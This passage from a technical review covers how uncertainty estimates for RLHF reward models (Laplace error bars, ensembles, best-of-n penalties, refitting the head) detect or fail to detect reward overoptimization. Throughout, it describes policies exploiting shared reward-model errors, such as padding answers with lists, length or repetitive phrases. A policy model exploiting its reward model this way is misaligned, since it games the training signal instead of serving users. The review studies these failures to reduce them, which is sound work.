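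The coverage theorem assumes the calibration answers and the new answer are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. A policy trained against the reward model breaks this assumption, because its answers depend on the model's errors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge severe shift during policy optimization could make the intervals unreliable, and leave online experiments to future work.

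Their method uses the actual size of the interval, unlike dividing by σ² and rescaling. It converts the width into a noise variance, then subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the rewards in the group to estimate how much the answers really differ. As written, the formula divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645, but for Gaussian errors 1.645 standard deviations is only half the width. A calibrated interval would therefore give a noise variance four times too large. Once real noise made up a quarter of the variance in a group, the estimated signal would drop to nearly zero and the policy would learn almost nothing from that group. Intervals half as wide as they should be would give the right weights, but their coverage would be 59% instead of 90%.

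## Whether the error bar helps when picking the best of many answers

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This optimizes the predicted reward without training anything, and a larger n means stronger optimization. The method has no learning rate, KL coefficient or choice of checkpoint, so comparisons between error bars avoid many of the complications of the AdvPO experiments.

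### How strongly best-of-n selects

Rank all the answers the policy might write by their predicted reward, and let u be the share of the policy's output that scores no higher than a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives the KL divergence from the starting policy:

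KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since log u averages −1/n among winners. For n = 12,500 this is about 8.4 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The formula does not involve the reward model. At a given n, a good reward model and a bad one select equally hard, and so does a reward model with a penalty.

This expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. If a policy has two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most choose the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for one-word ones. The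 experimenter still sets the strength of selection exactly, because n determines the distribution of the winner's rank.

Using a smaller n is an alternative to an error-bar penalty and adds no computation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, for a broad class of selection methods including best-of-n, the true reward inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. It proposes HedgeTune, which adjusts the strength of selection and needs no error bar for individual answers. A penalty is therefore most convincing when it beats plain best-of-n at the n where plain best-of-n does best, and less convincing when it wins only at the largest n tried.

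### Laplace uncertainty inside the backbone

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these tests in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. Their policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, generated two answers to each training prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the better one. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on these labels. The policy then generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 other prompts.

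They trained the proxy with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each large weight matrix in the backbone fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. Only the thin matrices are trainable. The Laplace approximation then gives these weights a Gaussian posterior with covariance Σ, and the error bar is

√(gᵀΣg),

where g holds the derivatives of the reward with respect to the LoRA weights. This is the last-layer formula with g in place of φ, but it has a different meaning. The LoRA weights lie inside the backbone, so the method does not treat the features as known.

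To see why this matters for feature collapse, suppose the backbone computes a single feature, φ = a·x₁ + b·x₂, where x₁ is 1 for real sources and x₂ is 1 for invented ones. Pretraining set a and b to 1, and the head's weight is also 1. Both kinds of answer have φ = 1 and therefore the same last-layer error bar. The reward's derivatives with respect to a and b are (1, 0) for real sources and (0, 1) for invented ones. After 100 well-sourced training answers, with λ = 1 and unit noise, the error bar from uncertainty about a and b is 0.10 for real sources and 1 for invented ones. The method still assumes that the reward is close to linear in the weights near their trained values, so it replaces the assumption of realizability in φ with a weaker one in g.

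Without a penalty, the gold reward began to fall at large n. Yang and colleagues subtracted either k error bars or k times the variance from each score before picking the winner. Both versions improved the gold reward considerably, and the variance version was perhaps slightly better at low KL. They plot the results but don't tabulate them, so the gain is hard to quantify. They state in their conclusion that the method also gave the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but their results section covers only best-of-n.

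An ensemble of ordinary proxies also clearly outperformed a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. Yang and colleagues computed the combined variance by adding the members' variances and dividing by the square of the number of members, which assumes independent errors. Under this formula, five members with error bars of 0.5 would have a combined error bar of 0.22. But proxies trained on the same comparisons could easily all make the same mistake, in which case the combined error bar should still be 0.5. The formula also leaves out how much the members' scores disagree. An interval built from this error bar could therefore be much too narrow.

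The experiment is good evidence that a Bayesian error bar can improve selection. But it does not include a last-layer Laplace penalty on the same proxy, so it can't show whether an error bar with frozen features would have done as well.

### Last-layer ensembles and LoRA ensembles

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared uncertainty in the last layer with uncertainty inside the backbone, using ensembles of three. The first ensemble had three separate reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama. The second had three linear heads on one shared backbone, which was trained together with the heads and so was not strictly frozen. The third gave each member its own head and its own LoRA weights.

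The best-of-n experiments used n = 50, 100 and 200, with ten repeats of each. GPT-4 compared the selected answers with those of a GPT-3 baseline. All the ensembles had higher win rates than a single reward model, and the full and LoRA ensembles did best. Yang and colleagues describe the improvement from the last-layer ensemble as limited.

Part of the explanation is algebraic. The main results used the average score of the three members, and for heads on shared features

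(w₁ᵀφ + w₂ᵀφ + w₃ᵀφ)/3 = w̄ᵀφ,

where w̄ is the average of the three heads. The last-layer ensemble is therefore equivalent to one ordinary reward model with an averaged head. Averaging can reduce noise in the head, but it cannot correct a mistake in the features. Members with their own LoRA weights have different features, so their average is not equivalent to any single head on a shared φ.

The training data may also explain some of the difference. The LoRA ensemble first trained on simulated preferences and then on human ones, so its last updates came from the better labels. In a separate test on policies trained with PPO, the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 ± 0.12 out of 10 on a set of multi-turn questions, against 4.20 ± 0.10 for the last-layer ensemble. That gap is small enough to be due to chance.

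This comparison gives little evidence about error bars, because an average does not use the spread among ensemble members. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the members' standard deviation from the average, the results did not change significantly for either kind of ensemble. The selection may have been too mild for a penalty to matter, because picking the best of 200 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 4.3 nats from the original policy.

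The standard deviations may also have been uninformative because heads can disagree about the general level of the scores, as Banerjee and colleagues found. *RewardUQ* adds regularization to each head to limit this disagreement. Suppose the heads' real disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.1 for one answer and 0.5 for another, and disagreement about the general level adds an independent standard deviation of 2. The measured standard deviations are then 2.00 and 2.06, so the penalty is almost the same for both answers.

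*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) got a better result from three heads on a shared, trained backbone. It used the lowest of the three scores as the reward for PPO, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Over 15 passes through the data, the gold reward under ordinary PPO rose and then fell. The three heads largely prevented the fall and did about as well as three complete reward models.

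The minimum of three linear scores is not a linear score, so the argument about averaging does not apply. Disagreement between heads can be useful if the method penalizes it, although the test of this used reinforcement learning, not best-of-n. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum is "technically miscalibrated", but they present this as an advantage because the model's confident preferences were right more often than predicted.

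### Confidence intervals on strictly frozen features

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses the method closest to the neural-linear model. Liu, Lu and Sun removed the last layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, used the remaining network's 2,048 outputs as features, and kept that network frozen during preference training. They assume realizability for these features.

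Their addition to the usual model is that some people judge more reliably than others. The probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b becomes

σ( s(x) · (r(a) − r(b)) ),

where s(x) depends on the person's age, education, experience with language models and other characteristics. A person with a large s(x) nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward, and a person with s(x) near zero chooses almost at random. Liu and colleagues estimate s and r together from about 42,000 comparisons, a fifth of which they set aside for tuning. Because s is uncertain, the error bar on r becomes wider. The 95% interval for an answer's reward is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 error bars, and pessimistic best-of-n picks the answer with the highest lower end.

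In a simulation with three features and a truly linear reward, the 95% intervals for four inputs contained the true reward 92% to 94% of the time with 200 comparisons, and 95% of the time with 600. This confirms the formula for inputs fixed in advance when the reward is linear in the features. The simulation did not test inputs chosen for their high predicted rewards.

For the test on real answers, a 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward:

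| n | Gold reward, highest prediction | Gold reward, highest lower end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 5.7 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 2.7 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 5.5 |

Picking answers by the lower end of the error bar gave better results than plain best-of-n at every n, by about 1% to 2%, but it did not prevent overoptimization. The gold reward fell by about 50 points between n = 40 and n = 128 with or without the error bar. Reducing n from 128 to 40 would improve plain best-of-n nine times as much as adding the error bar at n = 128.

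Liu and colleagues also added the error bar to three other versions of best-of-n, which penalize short answers or distance from the starting policy. Across all four versions, the error bar helped in 17 of 20 comparisons. The 20 comparisons reuse the same answers and reward model, so they are much weaker evidence than 20 independent tests.

Two worked examples in the paper suggest why the effect is so small. Each gives a 95% interval for the difference in reward between two answers. One compares two film reviews, and the other compares two cocktail recipes, one of which drifts into unrelated messages. The half-widths are 1.161 and 1.162. If error bars are this similar across most answers, subtracting them lowers every score by nearly the same amount and rarely changes which answer wins. Two examples can't establish this, but the small gains are consistent with it.

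Liu and colleagues also miscalculate these intervals for differences. They add the variances of the two rewards, reasoning that the answers are independent because they come from different language models. But the uncertainty is in the head weights, which both rewards share. The correct variance uses the difference between the two feature vectors, as in the politeness example, and can be far smaller when the answers have similar features.

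The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small for an answer selected from many. The theorem for pessimistic best-of-n instead uses the ellipsoid, with a multiplier that depends on the number of features. With 2,048 features, the multiplier for 95% confidence is about 46. The paper does not report how often the real intervals contained the gold reward of the selected answers.

### Penalizing atypical answers

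Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, replace the Bayesian error bar with a measure of how atypical an answer is. They freeze the first ten layers of a reward model and train a second, smaller network to predict the output of those layers. The training data are answers from the policy, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, to school mathematics problems in the GSM8K dataset. The smaller network should predict the output well for typical answers and badly for atypical ones. They use its squared prediction error as the penalty, which they call caution.

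The method relies on frozen features from the middle of the reward model and uses no labels. They tested it on new GSM8K problems, on harder mathematics from MATH-500 and on varied reasoning tasks from BigBench-Hard, without retraining the smaller network. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct, first at the best n for each method and then at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
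|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalized reward at n = 512 beats the reward alone, even at the n where the reward alone does best. On the two harder datasets it does not, although it declines less than the reward alone. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best there. That is useful to anyone with an unreliable reward model, but it isn't evidence that the penalty measures the reward's error. With a good error bar, we could tell which high scores to trust, so combining it with the reward should work better than discarding the reward.

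Much of what the penalty detects seems to be formatting errors. The prompt asked for the final number after a special marker. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Yu and colleagues explain that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but some ignore the required format, and that the penalty filters these out. BigBench-Hard has many multiple-choice questions, so an accuracy of 1.7% is worse than guessing and is probably due to answers in the wrong format. These errors matter to users, but a simple format check might have caught many of them.

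The penalty worked better when the smaller network predicted the reward model's features than when it predicted the output of a randomly initialized network. At n = 512 and the same penalty strength, accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with the random network's output. Predictors with the full architecture had about half the error of the lightweight ones but selected slightly worse answers, because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well. The size of the penalty therefore depends on how capable the smaller network is, and there is no conversion from its error to points of reward.

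Yu and colleagues also prove that caution helps in a simplified linear model. Answers are Gaussian feature vectors, and the predicted reward is correct along a few familiar directions and wrong only along the others, which don't affect the true reward. With a suitable penalty, the expected loss compared with the best available answer stays bounded as n grows, while for plain best-of-n it grows like √log n.

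These assumptions favour the penalty. The model assumes that whatever makes an answer unfamiliar never makes it better, and that familiar features never hide an error, which rules out feature collapse. The model also does not reproduce overoptimization. If the spurious part of the score varies as much as the true part, plain best-of-n achieves 71% of the best possible expected reward at every n above 1, so its true reward keeps rising with n, though more slowly than it could. In the experiments, accuracy fell.

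### Why selection is an easier test than reinforcement learning

Best-of-n samples every candidate from the starting policy. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, that policy had also written the answers used to train the proxy. Selecting among the candidates can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the starting policy.

This limit also applies to errors in coverage. If an interval misses the gold reward for a share p of ordinary answers, it misses for the selected answer with probability at most np, because the selected answer can be a miss only if at least one of the n candidates is. For n = 20, intervals that miss 0.25% of ordinary answers must cover at least 95% of selected answers. This holds for any selection rule and does not require realizability. An experimenter could estimate p by scoring a few thousand ordinary answers with the gold model. For n = 12,500,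 the same guarantee would require a miss rate of about 4 in a million, which is much harder to check.

Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. With β = 0.05, a half-point lead in predicted reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000, more than the factor of 12,500.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, a policy that had undergone extreme training was asked to name a company that gives back to the community. It produced a long string of phrases such as "ensure quality and quality", which the proxy scored at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9. If the starting policy wrote something like this once in a billion answers, sampling 12,500 candidates per prompt would produce it for about one prompt in 80,000. A successful best-of-n test therefore shows that an error bar can sort the answers a fixed policy already writes, but it provides almost no evidence about answers that become common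 only through training.

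## Whether the errors that matter lie in the features or in the last layer

Penalties based on the last layer improved some policies and did little for others. One possible reason is that some of a reward model's mistakes would remain under any choice of head. Suppose we knew the true reward r\* of every answer an optimized policy writes, and let w̃ be the head that predicts those rewards with the smallest average squared error. The squared error of the trained head ŵ then splits exactly into two parts:

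E[(r\* − ŵᵀφ)²] = E[(r\* − w̃ᵀφ)²] + E[((w̃ − ŵ)ᵀφ)²].

The cross term is zero because the least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the features. The term E[(r\* − w̃ᵀφ)²] is the feature error, which no head can remove. The other term on the right is the head error, the only part that a frozen-feature error bar is meant to estimate. Realizability implies that the feature error is zero.

Training several heads on one frozen backbone doesn't reveal the feature error either. Every head makes the same feature error on a given answer, so it cancels when we subtract one head's score from another's. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves more generally that nothing computed from the judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. This is because adding any function of the answer to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's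 error leaves all the scores unchanged. In one of the paper's tests, a panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, although noise in the measure of quality would lower that estimate.

### Disagreement among copies of one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between reward models predicts their errors. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random last layer, and fine-tuned each whole network on a random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, so summaries given a 70% chance of being preferred won roughly 70% of the time. They were also broadly calibrated on summaries of news articles, although the models had trained only on Reddit posts.

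To measure the error of each prediction, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability of each preference. They trained a separate model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label worked no better than choosing at random.

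Even good error bars could produce a correlation of only 0.36. An error bar gives the typical size of an error, so even a perfect one can't predict the size of each individual error. If errors are Gaussian and their true standard deviation typically varies by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, a perfect error bar would have a rank correlation with error of about 0.36. The correlation could therefore be low because the comparisons were all about equally uncertain. Gleave and Irving suspect instead that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are too similar to disagree about the mistakes they inherit from it. They used only one pretrained model of each size, so their experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

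If their explanation is right, strictly frozen features make the problem worse, because ensemble members with a frozen backbone can differ only in the head, while theirs could differ in every layer.

The result is weaker evidence about the formula √(φᵀH⁻¹φ) than about ensembles. With frozen features, the regularised loss has a single minimum, so heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons end up with the same weights. They then agree on every answer, even if a different sample of comparisons would have given very different weights. The formula includes this sampling error, so it may rank head errors better than an ensemble does, but it still omits the feature error.

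### Changing the pretraining seed

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

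The models differed much more in which answer they scored highest. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from 64 summaries or 32 chat replies, and the other reward models then scored that answer. The table shows the average scores. Its last column, calculated from those scores, is the share of the selecting model's excess score that models with the same pretraining also gave.

| Task and model size | Score from the chooser | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seed | Share of excess |
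|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 73% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 71% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 53% |
| Chat, 220 million | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 | 64% |
| Chat, 770 million | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 | 52% |
| Chat, 3 billion | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 41% |

For the largest models on TL;DR, the model that selected the response scored it 0.53 points higher than models with other pretraining seeds did. Models that shared its pretraining seed also scored the response higher than those models did, by 0.28 points. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning would therefore miss about half of the overrating that a change of pretraining seed reveals. The table doesn't show errors common to all five pretraining seeds.

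These shared errors depend on the backbone, but they may lie in the head rather than the features. Two backbones can both contain enough information to score an answer correctly and still lead to different heads, because the comparisons leave some directions of feature space undetermined. Models with the same backbone then tend to repeat the same head error, which a last-layer error bar could in principle cover. Changing the pretraining seed shows that the backbone matters, but not whether a better head on the same backbone would fix the problem.

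Reward models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by sampling five summaries per post from the policy every 2,000 steps and checking how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Some of the uncertainty did rise as the policy moved, which is encouraging for error bars in general, but much of it could be detected only by comparing models with different backbones.

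Ensembles of five reward models picked better summaries when their members had different pretraining seeds rather than only different fine-tuning seeds. In a test where 3-billion-parameter reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model preferred a single model's choice to the starting policy's answer 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% for one with different pretraining seeds. LoRA ensembles also outperform last-layer ensembles in best-of-n sampling, which suggests that diversity inside the backbone helps, since LoRA lets members differ there.

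### Mistakes that every ensemble member made

Policies can exploit some errors even when the ensemble members were pretrained with different seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues found several behaviors in policies trained against 770-million-parameter reward models that every ensemble member rewarded to some degree. On chat prompts, the share of replies written as lists rose from 8% in the human preference data to about 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

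A last-layer error bar would probably not have flagged the lists, because it is designed to detect unfamiliar features and the policy made a familiar format much more common. The reward models were trained on about 22,000 pairs of chat replies, and lists made up about 8% of the preferred replies and about 8% of the rejected ones. If the two replies in a pair were lists independently of each other, about 3,200 pairs compared a list with something else. For a feature that equals 1 for lists and 0 otherwise, and is unrelated to the other features, the error bar would be only about 0.035.

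The source of the error is less clear. Any reasonable backbone can represent whether an answer is a list, but its features may not represent whether a list suits the question. If they don't, no linear head can score lists correctly. The features could also be adequate and the head's weight on lists too high. The labels could also be at fault. On TL;DR, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and the policy amplified that preference far beyond anything in the data.

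*HARVE* (2026) treats a reward model's preference for an exploitative answer over a good one as an error in the head. It collects pairs of answers where this happens and averages the difference between their final hidden states. It then edits the head to make the score less sensitive to that direction and leaves the backbone unchanged. If the edit corrects the scores and leaves other judgements intact, the features already contained enough information to score those answers better. The edit would be impossible if feature collapse had made the answers indistinguishable, because their hidden states would not differ.

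AdvPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues whose error bar rose during overoptimization, optimizes against the worst case in an analytically computed uncertainty set. Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that this accounts for the limited number of preference pairs, but not for uncertainty in the pretrained representations. This follows from the formula, and the objection is serious because changing the pretraining exposed so much extra disagreement. However, Eisenstein and colleagues did not run AdvPO, and the shared reward hacks they found also defeated ensembles that varied the pretraining. Adding uncertainty about the backbone would help, but it wouldn't guarantee coverage.

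### A Bayesian head on a backbone tuned for rewards

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) tests last-layer uncertainty on more recent models. It compares a Bayesian linear head with an ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA models, and a method that randomly switches off features. The backbones are either general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

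The paper ranks methods by how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two answers don't overlap. With T correct and F incorrect predictions, of which C_T and C_F are confident, the score is

C_T / (T + 0.2F) − C_F / (F + 0.2T).

For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 60 of them confidently, and is confidently wrong on 5, its score is 0.71 − 0.14, or about 0.58.

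The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, though the neural-network heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons. Both methods did well with Skywork models as the backbone, but with general-purpose Qwen 3 they did worse than the two methods that also trained the backbone. A good Bayesian treatment of the head therefore did not make up for features unsuited to scoring answers.

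For two representative models, the average gap between predicted and observed preference probabilities was below 0.10, and the corresponding error for the interval bounds was below 0.01. Across all models, the average gap was typically below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04, but the bound error rose sharply for the neural-network heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The bound error is zero for extremely wide intervals, but it can also be low for very narrow ones. With zero-width intervals, it would equal half the ordinary calibration error, because it counts gaps in only one direction and each comparison is included in both orders. A model with an ordinary error of 0.02 would therefore have a bound error of 0.01 even without an uncertainty estimate.

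The intervals for the Bayesian head were very narrow. They extended half an error bar on each side of the prediction, which gives 38% coverage for a Gaussian. Dropping the logistic weights, which are at most 1/4, also shrinks the error bar by at least half in directions that the data cover well, so under the full Laplace posterior the intervals would have at most a 20% chance of containing the reward in those directions. Narrow intervals overlap less often, so they produce more confident predictions, which raises the ranking score if most predictions are right.

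No policy was trained against these reward models, which *RewardUQ* gives as a limitation, so the results don't show how much feature error a policy could find.

### Whether better backbones shrink the problem

Defenders of frozen features can argue from these results that feature error is temporary. If reward-tuned backbones make last-layer methods work well on a benchmark, better backbones may leave only errors in the last layer. The reward hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues found involved models that are small by current standards. Several of those hacks exploited length or formatting, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs have reached state-of-the-art robustness to both. The table above also offers some support, since the share of overrating tied to pretraining was lowest for the largest models on both tasks.

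However, size alone doesn't seem to be enough. On TL;DR, models with the same pretraining shared 0.28 points of excess score at 3 billion parameters, compared with 0.21 at 220 million. *RewardUQ* reports that the benefit of larger models diminished, which it attributes to greater overconfidence.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that a backbone's influence can persist through reward-model training. They trained reward models based on Llama and Gemma with the same comparisons and settings. The models scored every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama model gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma model to words about love and friendship. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped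 narrowing. About 100,000 comparisons from another dataset largely removed it, but a Qwen-based reward model still differed from both.

The original language models showed the same gap, and it generally widened with size. There is no correct answer to what the greatest thing ever is, so we can't tell from these results which reward model is wrong. But the results show that two teams with identical preference data could get different rewards because they chose different backbones, and a last-layer error bar doesn't account for that choice.

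Fine-tuning a backbone can reduce feature error on answers like those in the training data while increasing it elsewhere. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compares frozen and fine-tuned backbones after training on 8,000 comparisons. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 62.2% to 66.1% on comparisons similar to the training data. It lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 65.1% on a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, which the paper attributes to distortion of the pretrained features. With enough preference data, the fine-tuned model can overtake the frozen one.

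Coverage can fall even when the backbone improves. Suppose the feature error on some kind of answer is typically 0.10, and the head's error bar is also 0.10 and correctly describes the head error. A 95% interval then contains the true reward 83% of the time. If a better backbone halves the feature error to 0.05 and more comparisons shrink the error bar to 0.02, the typical total error falls from 0.14 to 0.05, but coverage falls to 53%. To maintain coverage, the feature error must shrink at least as fast as the error bar, and collecting more comparisons doesn't ensure that.

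### Refitting only the head

A direct way to separate the two kinds of error is to refit the last layer on answers from the optimized policy. An experimenter first trains a policy against the reward model until the gold reward falls, then collects trusted labels for the policy's answers. They refit the last layer on some of these labels, leaving the backbone unchanged, and measure the error on the rest. Any error that refitting removes came from the last layer, and what remains comes from the features, apart from noise in the labels and sampling error in the refitted layer.

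Researchers already use this procedure on classifiers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that retraining the last layer on held-out data works significantly better than reusing the training data. A refitting test should therefore use answers that were not used to train the backbone. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues used the method to measure what features contain in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). Ordinary training produced features about as good as those from specialised methods for avoiding spurious cues, but the architecture and pretraining made a large difference to feature quality.

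Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, refitted the last layer on medical data and found that the classifiers could still rely on spurious cues. One possible cause is poor features. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), training can leave a network with worse features than it had after pretraining if the relevant property predicts the label less reliably than the spurious one. A reward model with this problem would learn to detect whether an answer looks well sourced but not whether its sources exist.

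Refitting the head on the policy's answers alone can make an error in the features look like an error in the head. In the earlier example of feature collapse, answers with real and invented sources all had features (1, 0), and the trained policy wrote 50 answers with invented sources for every one with real sources. A head refitted to those answers would predict −0.96, and the typical error would fall from almost 2 to about 0.3, even though the features carry no information about the sources. The error would fall because nearly all of these answers are bad, and the new head would be wrong about the well-sourced answers in the original data.

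The same thing happens in the length example, where answers of length 1 have a true reward of 1 and answers of length 3 have a true reward of −1. A head refitted only to the long answers predicts them perfectly, but a head fitted equally to both lengths predicts −0.2 for the short answers and −0.6 for the long ones, which are errors of 1.2 and 0.4. An error bar meant to hold for both the starting policy and the optimized one needs a single head that works for both, so the refit should use a mixture of their answers, and the error should be reported for each group.

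The result also depends on the number of labels. With 512 features and 5,000 directly scored answers, sampling error in the new head raises the average squared error by about a tenth of the label-noise variance. Repeating the refit with different numbers of labels would show whether the error is still falling as labels are added. Comparisons carry less information than direct scores, so a test based on them would need more labels.

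Label noise can look like feature error because no head can predict it. Afrin and Shihab show how to separate the two with two independent labels per answer. Their method subtracts the prediction from each label and multiplies the two differences. Averaged over many answers, this product gives the model's squared error without the noise, because the noise in one label is unrelated to the noise in the other. If the true squared error is 0.25 and each label has noise with variance 1, a single label gives an estimate of 1.25, while the product gives 0.25.

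Two language models may not be independent enough to supply those labels, and they may not agree. Afrin and Shihab found that two learned judges had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. People who check the sources would be a better choice, as would an automatic verifier where the task allows one. A gold model built on a similar backbone could share the feature errors that the test is meant to detect.

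A nonlinear head would help interpret the remaining error. If a small neural network on the same frozen features removes most of it, the features contain the necessary information and only the linear head is inadequate. If only retraining the whole network removes most of it, the backbone had probably discarded that information or encoded it too weakly to use. Both cases violate realizability, but a better head would fix only the first.

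The refit also allows a fairer test of the original interval. We can check how often the interval contains the refitted head's prediction, which tests whether it correctly describes head error, and how often it contains the true reward. If coverage is good for the refitted prediction but poor for the true reward, the Bayesian calculation is working and the features are the problem. If coverage is poor for both, the interval does not correctly describe even head error.

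Retraining the whole reward model can't show whether its errors were in the features or in the last layer. Ackermann and colleagues improved their policies by retraining the reward model every few updates on the original comparisons, reweighted to resemble the current policy's answers. Their gains show that the reward model had correctable errors, but the correction could have come from any layer.

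*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to the refitting test. It puts a linear head on frozen features from a model trained on images and text, and uses the head's score to choose the best of several captions. Retraining the head on verified outputs from the policy improved the choice of captions, so part of the original error could be corrected without changing the features. It also lowered accuracy on a standard benchmark. This could mean that no single linear head fits both kinds of data, or that the new training set contained too few examples like those in the benchmark. Refitting the head to both kinds of data together would distinguish these explanations.

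## Whether success depends on new labels for the shifted inputs

Refitting a head on the optimized policy's answers requires someone to label them. RLHF against a fixed reward model collects no such labels during training. Most of the experiments that made frozen-feature methods popular did, because the algorithm received the true reward for each input it chose before choosing the next.

### Neural-linear bandits

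The best-known of these experiments are the contextual bandit tests by Riquelme and colleagues. At each step the learner sees a context, such as nine measurements from a space shuttle flight, and picks one of several actions. The neural-linear learner keeps a separate posterior over head weights for each action. It samples one head from each posterior and takes the action whose sampled head predicts the highest reward, a rule called Thompson sampling. An action with a wide error bar occasionally gets a very high sampled prediction, so the learner tries it. This policy therefore favors uncertain actions, whereas a pessimistic policy would avoid them.

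The features in these experiments were frozen only briefly. The learner updated the Bayesian regression after every observation. By default, it also trained the network on 20 batches of 512 examples every 20 steps, then recomputed the features of all past inputs and refitted the regression to them.

The table shows the reward each method lost, as a percentage of what a random agent lost. The greedy network always takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The linear model applies the same Bayesian regression to the raw inputs, without a network. In the last two columns, the learner must find high rewards near the edge of the wheel described earlier.

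| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester | Wheel, large regions | Wheel, smallest regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy network | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 | 25.1 | 104.2 |
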